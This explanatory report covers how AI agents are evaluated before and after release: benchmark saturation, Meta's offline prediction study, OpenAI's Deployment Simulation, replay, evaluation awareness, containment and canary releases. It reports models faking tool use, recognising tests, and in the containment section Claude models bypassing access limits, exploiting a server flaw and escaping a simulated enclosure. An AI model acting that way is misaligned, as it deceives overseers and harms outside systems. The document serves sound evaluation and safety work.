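Maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. However, they also accepted only 68% of the human patches that their projects had merged years earlier. To account for this inconsistency, METR expressed each model's acceptance rate as a share of that 68%. The adjusted rate still averaged 24 percentage points below the benchmark score. Maintainers rejected some patches for style, but others because they broke other code or didn't solve the problem.

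*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* shows how a patch can pass a benchmark's test without solving the problem. Seaborn, a Python charting library, mishandled missing values when it fitted a curve to pairs of x and y. The test covered only pairs with both values missing, so a patch that failed when just one was missing could still pass.

METR's result does not mean that agents can't write acceptable code, because each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor would normally revise the patch after review. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is now several generations old. The study shows how much a test score and a user's verdict can differ, but the gap needs to be measured again for current models.

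One response is to write the user's standards into the grader. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from the AI company Cognition for which maintainers listed everything that would make them reject a patch. Any one of these faults reduces the score to zero. In June 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 13.4% on the hardest 50 tasks. In one task it had to send all warnings through a new function, but it used the function only for the first line of longer warnings and printed the other lines directly. The output was identical, so the patch would pass an ordinary test. It failed the maintainer's rule because a later change to the function would affect only the first line of those warnings. Such rules are still only a proxy for a maintainer's actual decision about a patch.

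Graders in customer service have the same difficulty. Zhou and colleagues asked participants after each conversation whether the agent had succeeded. Participants said it had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench's grader marked as failures, and that it had failed or only partly succeeded in 33% of those the grader marked as successes. Either verdict can be wrong, because the grader has known faults and a customer may be delighted with a refund that the policy forbids. The shop should record the ledger's result and the customer's opinion separately, since averaging them would hide cases where they conflict.

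### Scores near the ceiling

Once most versions pass most tasks, a benchmark is less able to show which version is better. The remaining differences may come from chance or faulty tasks. SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, reached this point in eight months, as the best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Some tests require details missing from the instructions, some instructions are misleading, and some tests pass incomplete work.

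A model that solved every sound task and failed every broken one would score about 70%. A model that scores 80.3% must therefore have passed broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of the benchmark, whether through lenient tests, lucky guesses or memory of the published solution. At scores this high, further gains may reflect better guesses about what will pass the grader. OpenAI had recommended the benchmark to other developers but has withdrawn the recommendation.

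Saturation also hides differences that users notice. Jain reports that on public benchmarks a small model such as Claude Haiku can sometimes match or beat GPT-5, while Cursor's own harder suite separates models that developers find different in use. Harder tasks leave room for scores to improve again, but they break the continuity of scores over time. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* notes that Cognition's leaderboard has already moved to version 2.0, and lists the two versions separately.

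The shop's regression suite has the same limitation by design, so comparing two good versions requires tasks that the agent still often fails.

### Meta's test of the whole chain

All these faults can occur together, along with evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that it is being tested), so the most direct check is to compare offline predictions with the results of live experiments. Li, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, did this at Meta for an assistant that uses tools and holds long conversations. An A/B test of the assistant takes seven days, and Meta has more candidate versions than it can test. The study covers 489 comparisons between a candidate and the version it might replace, from 27 experiments.

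Li and colleagues describe three alignments that have to hold if an offline prediction is to work.

- **Label to outcome.** Meta wanted to predict the change in users' engagement over seven days. It trained a classifier on a quicker signal, namely whether a user came back for a new session within six hours. If quick returns had nothing to do with weekly engagement, even a perfect classifier would predict the wrong thing.
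- **Scorer to behaviour.** The classifier learned from replies by earlier versions, and it has to respond sensibly to a candidate that writes differently.
- **Test set to experiment.** Meta cut 4,832 real conversations off at a user's message and had each candidate write the next reply, much like a replay that stops after one turn. Differences between candidates on these replies have to resemble the differences that appear with live users.

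If the label or the scorer is flawed, adjusting the numbers later can't fix it. The study tested the final prediction but did not separately establish that the label and the scorer were sound.

The classifier's average score for a candidate, minus its score for the control, is the raw prediction. It is not yet a change in weekly engagement, so Meta added a calibration step:

predicted change = d × (β<sub>1</sub>z<sub>1</sub> + β<sub>2</sub>z<sub>2</sub> + β<sub>3</sub>z<sub>3</sub> + β<sub>4</sub>z<sub>4</sub>)

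The four z values are known before any user sees the candidate. They include the classifier's score difference and whether the candidate's model is in a higher, lower or equal capability tier. The term d accounts for the experiment's length. Meta estimated the weights β from past experiments and then froze the formula. It has not published the weights.

To decide whether a prediction was firm enough to count, Li and colleagues resampled the test conversations 10,000 times and took the range that held the middle 95% of the results. If the whole range was above zero, they counted it as a prediction that engagement would rise, and if the whole range was below zero, as a prediction that it would fall. If the range included zero, they counted no prediction. They read the A/B test's 95% confidence interval the same way. A prediction was correct if the A/B test's interval lay entirely on the same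 side of zero, and wrong-direction if it lay entirely on the opposite side.

The main test used 113 comparisons from eight experiments that ran after the freeze. The calibrated method made 75 calls, the live experiments found 68 clear effects, and 58 calls matched one of these effects. Precision, the share of calls that were correct, was 58/75, or 77.3%. Recall, the share of clear effects that the method caught, was 58/68, or 85.3%. F1 combines the two:

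F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 58 / (75 + 68) = 81.1%

This kind of average stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a method can't get a high F1 by making a call on every case or only on the few it is sure of.

| Comparisons | Prediction | Calls | Clear live effects | Correct | Wrong direction | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 113 | Raw classifier | 72 | 68 | 24 | 31 | 34.3% |
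| All 113 | Calibrated | 75 | 68 | 58 | 0 | 81.1% |
| 35 between tiers | Raw classifier | 32 | 35 | 1 | 31 | 3.0% |
| 35 between tiers | Calibrated | 33 | 35 | 33 | 0 | 97.1% |
| 78 within a tier | Raw classifier | 40 | 33 | 23 | 0 | 63.0% |
| 78 within a tier | Calibrated | 42 | 33 | 25 | 0 | 66.7% |

The overall improvement is large, but nearly all of it comes from comparisons between models of different capability tiers. In those comparisons, the raw classifier confidently predicted the wrong direction. It had made the same error in an earlier batch of 90 comparisons, where all 22 of its predictions between tiers were in the wrong direction. Removing the tier from the formula brought the error back. Much of the 81.1% therefore depends on the models' tiers, which Meta knew before it ran any test. The classifier does contribute something, since on an older set of 84 comparisons the tier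 alone reached an F1 of 48.2%, the classifier alone 63.9% and the full formula 87.3%.

Most teams need help with the harder comparisons, between two prompts or two training stages of the same model. Here calibration added 3.7 points, but the gain ranged from 0 to 11.1 when Li and colleagues resampled whole experiments, so there may be no real gain. The calibrated method made 42 calls. It caught 25 of the 33 clear effects, and its other 17 calls were for changes where the live test found no clear effect. None of the 25 pointed the wrong way, but with so few calls, the true reversal rate could still be as high as about 11%. Even that figure assumes the comparisons were independent, and many of them shared a control.

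There are two other reasons to treat the study with some caution. Meta computed every prediction before the corresponding experiment began, but Li and colleagues chose the analysis, including the split by tier, after they knew the results. A few large experiments also supply most of the comparisons, and the calibrated F1 falls from 81.1% to 63.0% when each experiment counts equally.

Even so, the calibrated method did much better than Meta's alternatives. Meta had results from five other offline evaluators, a mixture of LLM judges and rule-based checks, for 157 comparisons. On these, the calibrated method scored 72.4% and the best of the five scored 46.7%. Guessing directions at random scored 41.0%, but on a different set, so the comparison is rough. An LLM judge that nobody has checked against live results may predict them little better than random guessing.

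In the same study, continuing 250 carefully chosen conversations for three simulated turns gave an F1 of 79.8%, compared with 68.2% for scoring single replies in 1,000 conversations with the same number of classifier calls. A broader analysis found a smaller gain that could have been due to chance. Still, simulated users may help predict which version is better, even while making both look better than they are.

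The most serious limit is that the score predicts engagement, which is not the same as usefulness, let alone safety. A person may return within six hours because the assistant helped or because it failed, and an assistant can raise engagement by dragging conversations out. At the refund shop, a customer who comes back the same afternoon probably had a refund go wrong. Li and colleagues therefore use their score to decide which candidates to test first, and reject it as grounds for a launch.

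A badly chosen target is also a problem in live tests. OpenAI's 2025 update to GPT-4o flattered users, yet it had looked good in live tests too. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) describes a more ordinary conflict, in which a company can usually raise its customer ratings by letting the AI resolve fewer cases. The shop could make its customers happier by sending every difficult case to staff, but it would learn little about its agent.

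### What an offline score can decide

Offline scores are good enough for choosing which candidates to test live, provided the team has checked such predictions against live results before. Suppose the shop has six new prompts and time to test two. It can rank all six offline, but it should write down each prediction before the live test and compare it with the result afterwards. The predictions must be right more often than a simple guess. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) points out that in most published A/B tests the new version won, so a judge that always prefers the new web page is right about 75–85% of the time without being able to tell good changes from bad ones. If 16 of the shop's last 20 changes improved results, always predicting an improvement would be right 80% of the time, and an offline score is useful only if it catches some of the four changes that didn't help.

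An offline failure can also be enough to stop a release. If a new version refunds $400 for a $40 kettle in the mock shop, and someone has read the trace and ruled out a faulty grader, there is no need to confirm the problem with real customers. A pass is weaker evidence than a confirmed failure like this, because it covers only the cases in the suite.

The shop still needs a live test when it wants to state how many customers the agent will satisfy, or when a change is unlike those in its record. Scores from Meta's raw classifier tracked live results tolerably within a tier but ran in the opposite direction between tiers, and nobody could have detected this from the offline scores alone. Moving the refund agent to a much stronger model, adding a tool or opening in a new country could each stop offline scores from predicting live results, even if they had done so for a year.

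The same applies when the effect depends on how people react. Jain reports that Cursor's live experiments catch changes whose output satisfies an offline grader but works less well for developers. Adding "Please be brief" could be such a change for the shop. The ledger would show the same $40 payment in every test, but real customers who received one short sentence with no payment date might write in again to ask where the money was.

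## Can real use be rehearsed before release?

A company whose agent is already in use can test a new version on real sessions, as well as invented ones, before any customer sees its work. One method, replay, gives the new version the recorded opening of a real session and lets it continue. The other, a shadow run, sends live requests to the old and new versions at the same time, but doesn't show customers the new version's answers or carry out its actions.

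With replay, the refund shop can put the same thousand openings to six candidates and compare them in pairs. A shadow run uses today's requests and today's orders, so it includes the courier strike that began this morning, but the shop can't repeat it and pays for a second model on every session it copies. (All figures for the shop in this section are illustrative.)

### Where the recording runs out

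Both methods are straightforward for a chatbot that only returns text. They are harder to use with an agent because its next step depends on what its tools return, and some of those tools change the systems they act on.

Suppose that in the recorded kettle session the old version checked the customer's identity, fetched the order and the policy, and paid $40. In the replay, the new version requests the courier's tracking record before it pays. The old version never requested that record, so the recording doesn't include it. Once the new version takes a different action, the recorded tool results no longer apply, and something else has to supply the next one. A replay can also go wrong when the requests match, because time has passed since the recording. If the shop replays an April session on 1 June against its current database, a complaint that arrived on day 30 appears to arrive on day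 90, and the agent will rightly refuse it.

The customer's recorded replies can't change either. "Yes, the blue one" answered the old version's question, and it makes no sense if the new version has asked for a photograph. The simplest replay therefore stops after the new version's next response, as Meta's did when it predicted the results of engagement experiments. An agent may make a dozen tool calls within that response.

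A shadow run avoids stale data because tools that only read can query the live systems. Tools that write are harder to handle, because the shadow copy must not pay a second $40 refund or send an email. The harness has to intercept those requests and return a simulated response. If it returns "payment made" and the agent then checks the ledger, the agent finds no payment and may try again or tell the customer that the refund failed. If the old version pays first, the shadow copy finds the $40 refund already paid and declines to pay it again, which a careless grader marks as an error. Some tools that look harmless also write, such as an identity check that would text the customer two codes if both versions ran it.

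A shadow copy of the new version can't hold its own conversation with a customer, because the customer sees only the old version's replies. Each time the customer writes, the shop can give the shadow copy the real conversation so far and grade its next response. But the shop won't know how customers would react to those responses until it shows them to some customers.

### OpenAI's Deployment Simulation

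OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) presents a large-scale form of replay, which the company calls Deployment Simulation and uses to forecast how often a new model will misbehave. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, set out five steps:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to and including that message.
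2. Have the new model write the next response.
3. Run an automated audit over these responses, looking for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, freeze the grader for each kind (here the prompt for an LLM judge), and measure how often each occurs. That rate is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on the new model's real traffic and compare the results with the forecast.

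Because the sample is random, its rate directly estimates the live rate, which a set of prompts chosen for difficulty cannot do. On OpenAI's difficult prompts about hate, GPT-5.4 gave unsafe replies 5.7% of the time, while the rate in live use was 0.039%. Freezing the graders stops anyone from adjusting them, even innocently, after seeing the live results.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from the deployments of GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2 and 5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from disallowed sexual content to lying about the use of tools. Williams and colleagues left out business customers, OpenAI's coding agent and conversations with attached files, so the main results concern ordinary consumer chat. The team made only the GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the outcomes. For the earlier models, it worked out afterwards what the method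 would have predicted.

#### Direction and size

The main alternative for forecasting the direction of change was a set of "challenging prompts", real prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved. They cover nine kinds of disallowed content, so three upgrades gave 27 comparisons. In 13 of these, the live rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment Simulation got the direction right in 12 of the 13, and the challenging prompts in 7. Three of the challenging prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where no model gave an unsafe reply, so the only possible forecast was no change. Across all 27 comparisons the gap was smaller, with 20 correct for Deployment Simulation and 16 for the challenging prompts.

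Sizes are harder to forecast. The table shows seven of the 20 behaviours, in incidents per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, live | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
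| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The rate of lying about tools tripled, and the forecast came within 5% of the new rate. But calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search, was 21 times as common as forecast. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would do it as often as GPT-5.2 would have been wrong by a factor of only about three. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all its forecasts.

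That cheap assumption, that every rate stays where it was, turned out to be hard to beat. For GPT-5.4, Deployment Simulation was closer on 11 of the 20 behaviours but had no advantage overall. The team scored each forecast by how surprising the live count would be if the forecast were true:

loss = −[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

Here p is the forecast rate and K is the number of incidents found in N live replies. A lower loss is better. Deployment Simulation's advantage in forecasting lying about tools was smaller than its disadvantage in forecasting fabricated facts and calculator hacking. Without those last two behaviours, it would have had the lower loss.

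It did better where rates changed a lot. It had a smaller error than assuming no change on eight of the 11 behaviours that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but on only three of the nine that changed less. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because assuming no change is bound to do badly on behaviours selected for having changed, and nobody knows before release which ones those will be. The shop could sensibly use last month's rate as the default and treat a large forecast change as a reason to read the responses behind it.

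The forecasts' advantage over challenging prompts is also uncertain. Williams and colleagues registered their first GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. The original forecasts' advantage over the challenging prompts could have been chance (p = 0.13). The revised forecasts had a clearer advantage (p = 0.006), but p rose to 0.047 after the team corrected errors in its data. The team made those corrections after the outcomes were known, so it does not treat the final figure as confirmation.

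#### New and rare failures

The audit in step 3 has had only one success, and it was retrospective. The audit would have found calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1, before release. But calculator hacking was fairly common, so this result is weak evidence that the audit would find rarer behaviours.

OpenAI estimates that its experiments could not measure behaviours rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays. The shop's test would be less sensitive. If it replays one day's 20,000 sessions and finds no case of a fault, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 20,000 (the 95% upper limit), or three customers a day. Replaying more ordinary sessions is also unlikely to reveal a fraud that nobody has tried yet.

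#### Why forecasts miss

A forecast can fail because people ask the new model different things, or because the replay doesn't reproduce the conditions in which the live model works. Williams and colleagues separated these causes after release by replaying GPT-5.4 on openings from its own deployment:

forecast / live rate = (rate on old openings / rate on new openings) × (rate on new openings / live rate)

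The forecast is the rate on old openings. In the first fraction on the right, only the openings differ, so it isolates the effect of changed requests. In the second, only the environment differs. Suppose the shop forecasts wrong refusals in 2% of sessions but finds 6% after release. It then replays the new version on sessions from after the release and gets 3%. Changed requests made the forecast too low by a factor of 1.5, and an unrealistic replay made it too low by a factor of 2. In other cases, one error can make the forecast too low while the other makes it too high, so they partly cancel and a poor simulation looks accurate.

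For GPT-5.4, the environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The team suspects the main cause was generating its replays with different software from the live service, which it says it has since corrected. That is encouraging, because a company can fix its own software more easily than it can predict what users will ask. Openings from recent conversations may help with predicting requests. For the typical behaviour, rates varied more during one model's deployment than between successive models, although changes to ChatGPT's instructions during those months may explain some of this.

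### Simulating the tools

Real use of a coding agent is hard to rehearse because a single run may include hundreds of tool calls, many of which depend on files or services that have since changed. Restoring them all to their earlier state is often infeasible, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead used a second language model to simulate each tool's response.

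They tested this on about 120,000 runs by OpenAI employees of Codex, the company's coding agent, all from cases where they had the full state of the code. GPT-5.4 had produced the original runs, GPT-5.5 was the new model, and GPT-5.4 also played the tools. The simulator could draw on four aids:

- the original run, so that an identical request gets an identical result, including any temporary failure;
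- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which the simulator can actually execute commands that don't need a network;
- a searchable database of past tool requests and results from other runs;
- read-only access to network services.

Another copy of GPT-5.4 tested the simulation's realism by reading a real and a simulated continuation of the same opening and trying to pick the real one. It mistook the simulation for the real one 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

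That result shows that GPT-5.4 couldn't tell the difference, but there may still have been one. The team had tuned the simulator over eight rounds against this kind of judge, and the simulator and judge were the same model, so they may share blind spots. As a more direct check, the team replayed GPT-5.4 on its own runs and compared the rates of misbehaviour with the real ones. OpenAI says the rates agreed "just about, within error bars". Using the same method, the team forecast that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories.

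The original run also helps least when the new model takes a very different path, which is when testers most want to see what happens. Recreating a past session is easier for the shop than for a coding company, because the shop has only five tools. It can restore the order database to its state when the session began, set the clock back, serve the policy that was in force, and send payments to a mock ledger. A language model would only need to invent the courier's replies and anything else that comes from outside the shop.

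### Replaying other people's conversations

A company launching its first agent has no agent sessions to replay, and outside auditors can't see a company's private sessions. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried the same method on WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations that volunteers had with older OpenAI models in 2023 and 2024. They had newer models rewrite the last reply in about 100,000 of them.

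Forecasts based on WildChat were less accurate but still useful. In the analysis by Williams and colleagues, their average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data. They correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Testing with WildChat also elicited calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate close to that in live use, although conversations from 2023 could not have contained this behavior.

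The method did far worse on the six categories of behaviour most relevant to agents, such as lying about tools or misreporting finished work. On one measure, Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times larger for these categories than for the rest. WildChat contains little that resembles an agent's work. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two messages from the user, and 3% consisted of only a greeting. For a first launch, the shop's old chats between customers and human staff would probably be better material than any public collection, if the shop has permission to use them.

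### When the model knows it is a test

Replay may also trigger less evaluation awareness than written tasks do. If a model behaves well only when it detects signs of a test, it will pass every test it recognises and then act differently with customers.

Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They gave a separate copy of the model the full record and asked whether it came from a test or from real use. They searched the model's written reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment (whether it acts as its developers intend). They also searched that reasoning for "metagaming", which is any reasoning about how others oversee or grade the model. The table compares real conversations, replays and five conventional tests. The scheming tests check for covert pursuit of the model's own ends, and the reward-hacking tests check for attempts to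 game the grading. The other three measure programming or mathematical ability.

| Material | Classed as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Scheming tests | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Reward-hacking tests | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
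| MonorepoBench | 99.51% | 0% | 16.91% |
| AIME | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

Conventional tests were recognizable by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request to write a file called solution.py. Most of the real conversations that the model mistook for tests came from people trying out its abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

The first column measures whether a model can recognize a test when asked, not whether it thought about being tested while it worked. On SWE-Bench, GPT-5.2 could always identify the test when asked but never wrote that anyone was testing its alignment. The other two columns rely on the model's written reasoning to reflect what drives its behavior. Part of the gap in metagaming may also come from the subject matter, because a scheming test naturally brings oversight to mind.

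Replays look real, which is unsurprising because everything in them except the last response is real. The experiment also used the easiest case, in which GPT-5.2 continued its own conversations. A new model has to continue from replies that a different model wrote, and an agent has to accept tool results that a third model made up. Either could be a clue that the session is a replay. GPT-5.2 is also several generations old, so current models may not show the same low rates. The shop can easily repeat the first measurement by mixing real and replayed sessions and asking its own model to sort them. If the model sorts them better than chance, the shop should find out how it recognized the replays before trusting their results.

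### Realism against containment

Tests are most realistic when agents use real tools, but the agents can then take unintended actions on real systems. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes four kinds of action by its Claude models. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form that it should not have, worked around a restriction to reach data behind an access token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal. A Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026), adds that Claude sent the Philadelphia police false information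 about a murder.

All of this happened without a hostile task. According to a Korean summary of the report, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), the cases described in detail arose during web searches, scientific analysis, form-filling and data collection. In most of them, Claude could not finish the task as given and worked around the obstacle instead of stopping. A refund agent that can't open a courier's tracking page is in much the same position.

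*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reported that Anthropic responded by cutting live web access for its internal evaluations until it has confirmed its security and monitoring measures. This stops evaluations from endangering other people's websites, but it also removes the setting in which some of these habits were discovered. A simulated website has only the forms and flaws that someone thought to include or a language model generated.

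More serious incidents had come earlier in the year, in tests of hacking ability for which Anthropic had switched off its models' usual safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Claude was told in an outside partner's test environment that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. One case dated from January, but Anthropic's first search of the records missed it, and the company found it only in August. In a separate test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, the internet access was intentional. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, with effects on real people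 and organisations. The institute no longer allows such access by default.

The usual worry about evaluation awareness is that a model will behave better because it suspects a test. In the misconfigured tests, the belief that nothing was real may instead have made harmful actions seem acceptable. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) suggests that the models may have explained away evidence that the systems were real. But this can't fully explain their behavior, because when Anthropic altered a transcript to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm and still took offensive actions.

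Anthropic concluded that it had been relying largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. In August it asked partners who test unreleased models without the usual safeguards to add several more:

- Tests of hacking ability run without internet access by default, and someone verifies this before each evaluation.
- The model under test first tries to escape the environment, under close human supervision and with orders to stop and report if it succeeds.
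- Testers confirm that the task can be solved, because an agent facing an impossible task tends to look for another way.
- The prompt states which targets and actions are allowed, and gives limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") and not as facts ("You do not have internet access").
- A monitor watches the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and ends the run if it goes out of bounds.

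The rule about wording matters because an instruction not to connect still applies if the configuration is wrong. A statement that there is no connection becomes false, and a model that finds a working one has some reason to think the connection is part of the exercise.

Most of these rules make the tests less realistic. According to the Korean summary, Anthropic thinks clearer limits in the tasks might have prevented some of the October failures, but also that ambiguous tasks arise every day in real use. A customer doesn't tell a refund agent which websites it may visit, for example. An agent that follows limits listed in the prompt may still overstep them when nobody has stated them.

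Developers can safely rehearse some real use with simulated tools. In the August report, Anthropic describes training a model on tasks that rewarded cheating, then testing it with another language model simulating every tool. The trained model escaped its simulated enclosure and attacked simulated outside companies, which shows that such tests can reveal this kind of behaviour without harming anyone. Several of Anthropic's public models did nothing as bad in the same scenarios. They may well be safer, but a simulation that reveals blatant misbehaviour in one model could still miss the milder misbehaviour Claude showed on real websites.

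In a sealed copy, where every payment goes to a mock ledger and no message can leave, the shop can give the agent vague requests, broken tracking pages and no stated limits, and see what it tries. A shadow run touches live systems, so the instructions should spell out the limits, and the shadow copy should log in with an account that cannot pay or send anything. Then, if the harness fails to intercept a refund, the payment system will still reject it.

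## How does a canary release work, and what can it detect?

In a canary release, a small share of real customers talk to the new version and receive real refunds from it. This can show how customers react to the new version, which a shadow run can't do because customers never see the new version's replies.

Davidovič and Beyer (2018), in *Canary Analysis Service*, trace the name to 1913, when the physiologist John Scott Haldane proposed taking a caged canary into a coal mine to detect dangerous gases. They describe a system at Google that judged hundreds of thousands of software changes a day on the same principle. According to Davidovich and Chamley, in *Canary analysis*, the navigation app Waze estimates that canary releases can prevent a quarter of its incidents, including most of those that users would notice. That estimate may not hold for agents, because an agent that wrongly refuses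 a refund is harder to spot than an app that crashes.

### Setting up the comparison

Suppose the refund shop wants to release a version with a new prompt. (All figures for the shop in this section are illustrative.) The shop first freezes every part of the version, including the model, prompt, tools and permissions. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which covers self-modifying agents, adds that a candidate version must not change itself during the canary. Otherwise the team would be monitoring a different agent from the one it tested offline.

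Next the shop randomly assigns 1% of customers to the new version and another 1% to a control group that stays on the old one. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, even in ways that nobody has recorded. Without it, a comparison is hard to interpret. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) reports 89.52% accuracy for a live customer-service agent and 79.00% for the older system, based on 1,508 sessions each. But customers reached the two systems through different entry points, so one system may have received easier questions. The researchers therefore call the comparison descriptive.

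The control group has to run at the same time as the canary. Google warns against replacing the old version everywhere and comparing results before and after, because after a Monday release this would compare weekend use with weekday use. At the shop, a courier strike just after the release could make a good new version look bad.

Engineers usually make the control group the same size as the canary. *Introducing Kayenta*, by Kaul and Phillips, describes a tool that Google and Netflix released in 2018 to automate the comparison. Kayenta compares the canary with newly started servers running the old software, because servers that have been running for weeks may behave differently. It is part of the release platform Spinnaker, whose guide *Best practices for configuring canary* recommends matching the start time, size and traffic of the two groups.

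The shop also decides in advance what it will measure and what will end the trial. Google suggests a dozen metrics at most, chosen for how well they reflect problems that users would notice. More metrics mean more false alarms. If the shop tested twelve unrelated metrics at the usual 5% level, a harmless version would set off at least one false alarm 46% of the time.

Kayenta combines its metrics into a score from 0 to 100, which it uses to promote the canary, roll it back or ask a person to decide. Many good results can hide one bad failure in a combined score, so Spinnaker lets engineers mark a metric as critical, which sets the whole score to zero if that metric fails. For the refund agent, a payment to the wrong person's card should be critical. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) suggests other triggers for rolling back an agent, such as alerts about leaked data and unusual patterns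 of tool calls. Somebody also needs the authority to stop the trial, including at night.

The shop must report every metric separately for each version. In an example from Google, a canary that receives 5% of traffic and fails 20% of requests raises the overall error rate by only one percentage point, which is easy to mistake for ordinary variation.

If the first stage goes well, the shop might extend the new version to 5% of customers, then 25%, then everyone. Google recommends watching for obvious problems, such as crashes and failed requests, in the small early stages and for subtler changes in the larger ones. If a metric crosses its limit, the shop rolls back the release.

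A team should then find out why the canary failed before trying again. Davidovič and Beyer warn that their own system learns what is normal from past releases, so if engineers keep retrying a harmful change, it eventually treats the harm as normal. Even in a system that doesn't learn, each retry gives a bad version another chance to pass by luck. If each trial has an 80% chance of catching a fault, the fault has a 49% chance of passing at least one of three trials.

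### How long it takes to see a loss

A canary and an A/B test can use the same random groups for different purposes. The canary is meant to catch harm, and in Google's system the question is "Is the canary meaningfully worse?" An A/B test estimates how much better or worse the new version is, which the shop needs to know if, for example, the new version costs more to run.

For a rate such as the share of sessions resolved, each group needs about this many sessions:

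n = (1.96 + 0.84)<sup>2</sup> × [p<sub>1</sub>(1 − p<sub>1</sub>) + p<sub>2</sub>(1 − p<sub>2</sub>)] / (p<sub>1</sub> − p<sub>2</sub>)<sup>2</sup>

Here p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub> are the two versions' true rates. The 1.96 limits false alarms in either direction to a combined 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For a fall from 80% to 78%, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.1716) / 0.0004, or about 6,500 sessions per group. The canary receives 200 sessions a day at 1% of traffic and 1,000 at 5%.

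| Sessions the new version resolves | Sessions needed per group | Days at 1% of traffic | Days at 5% of traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 70% | 290 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| 75% | 1,090 | 5.5 | 1.1 |
| 78% | 6,500 | 33 | 6.5 |
| 79% | 25,600 | 128 | 26 |

The shop can therefore detect a collapse within hours, but detecting a small loss takes weeks. After a first day at 1% with no alarm, the 95% interval on the difference is still about plus or minus 8 points. If the shop widens the release that evening, it has ruled out a collapse but not a loss of 400 resolved sessions a day.

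The shop can shorten the wait by using a larger control group. If it compares a 5% canary with all the remaining customers, it needs about 3,500 canary sessions instead of 6,500 to detect the same two-point fall. Cold servers matter less to a company that rents its model, but it should check that a small control group behaves like everyone else.

The shop can also adjust for what it already knows about each customer. *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022) shows on data from a Netflix canary that this kind of adjustment shortens the test. The shop could use the value of the order and the customer's past refunds, as long as it recorded both before the trial began.

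Repeat customers increase the number of sessions the shop needs, because two sessions with the same person provide less information than sessions with two different people. If every customer had two sessions and their results had a correlation of 0.3, the shop would need 30% more sessions, or about 8,500 per group.

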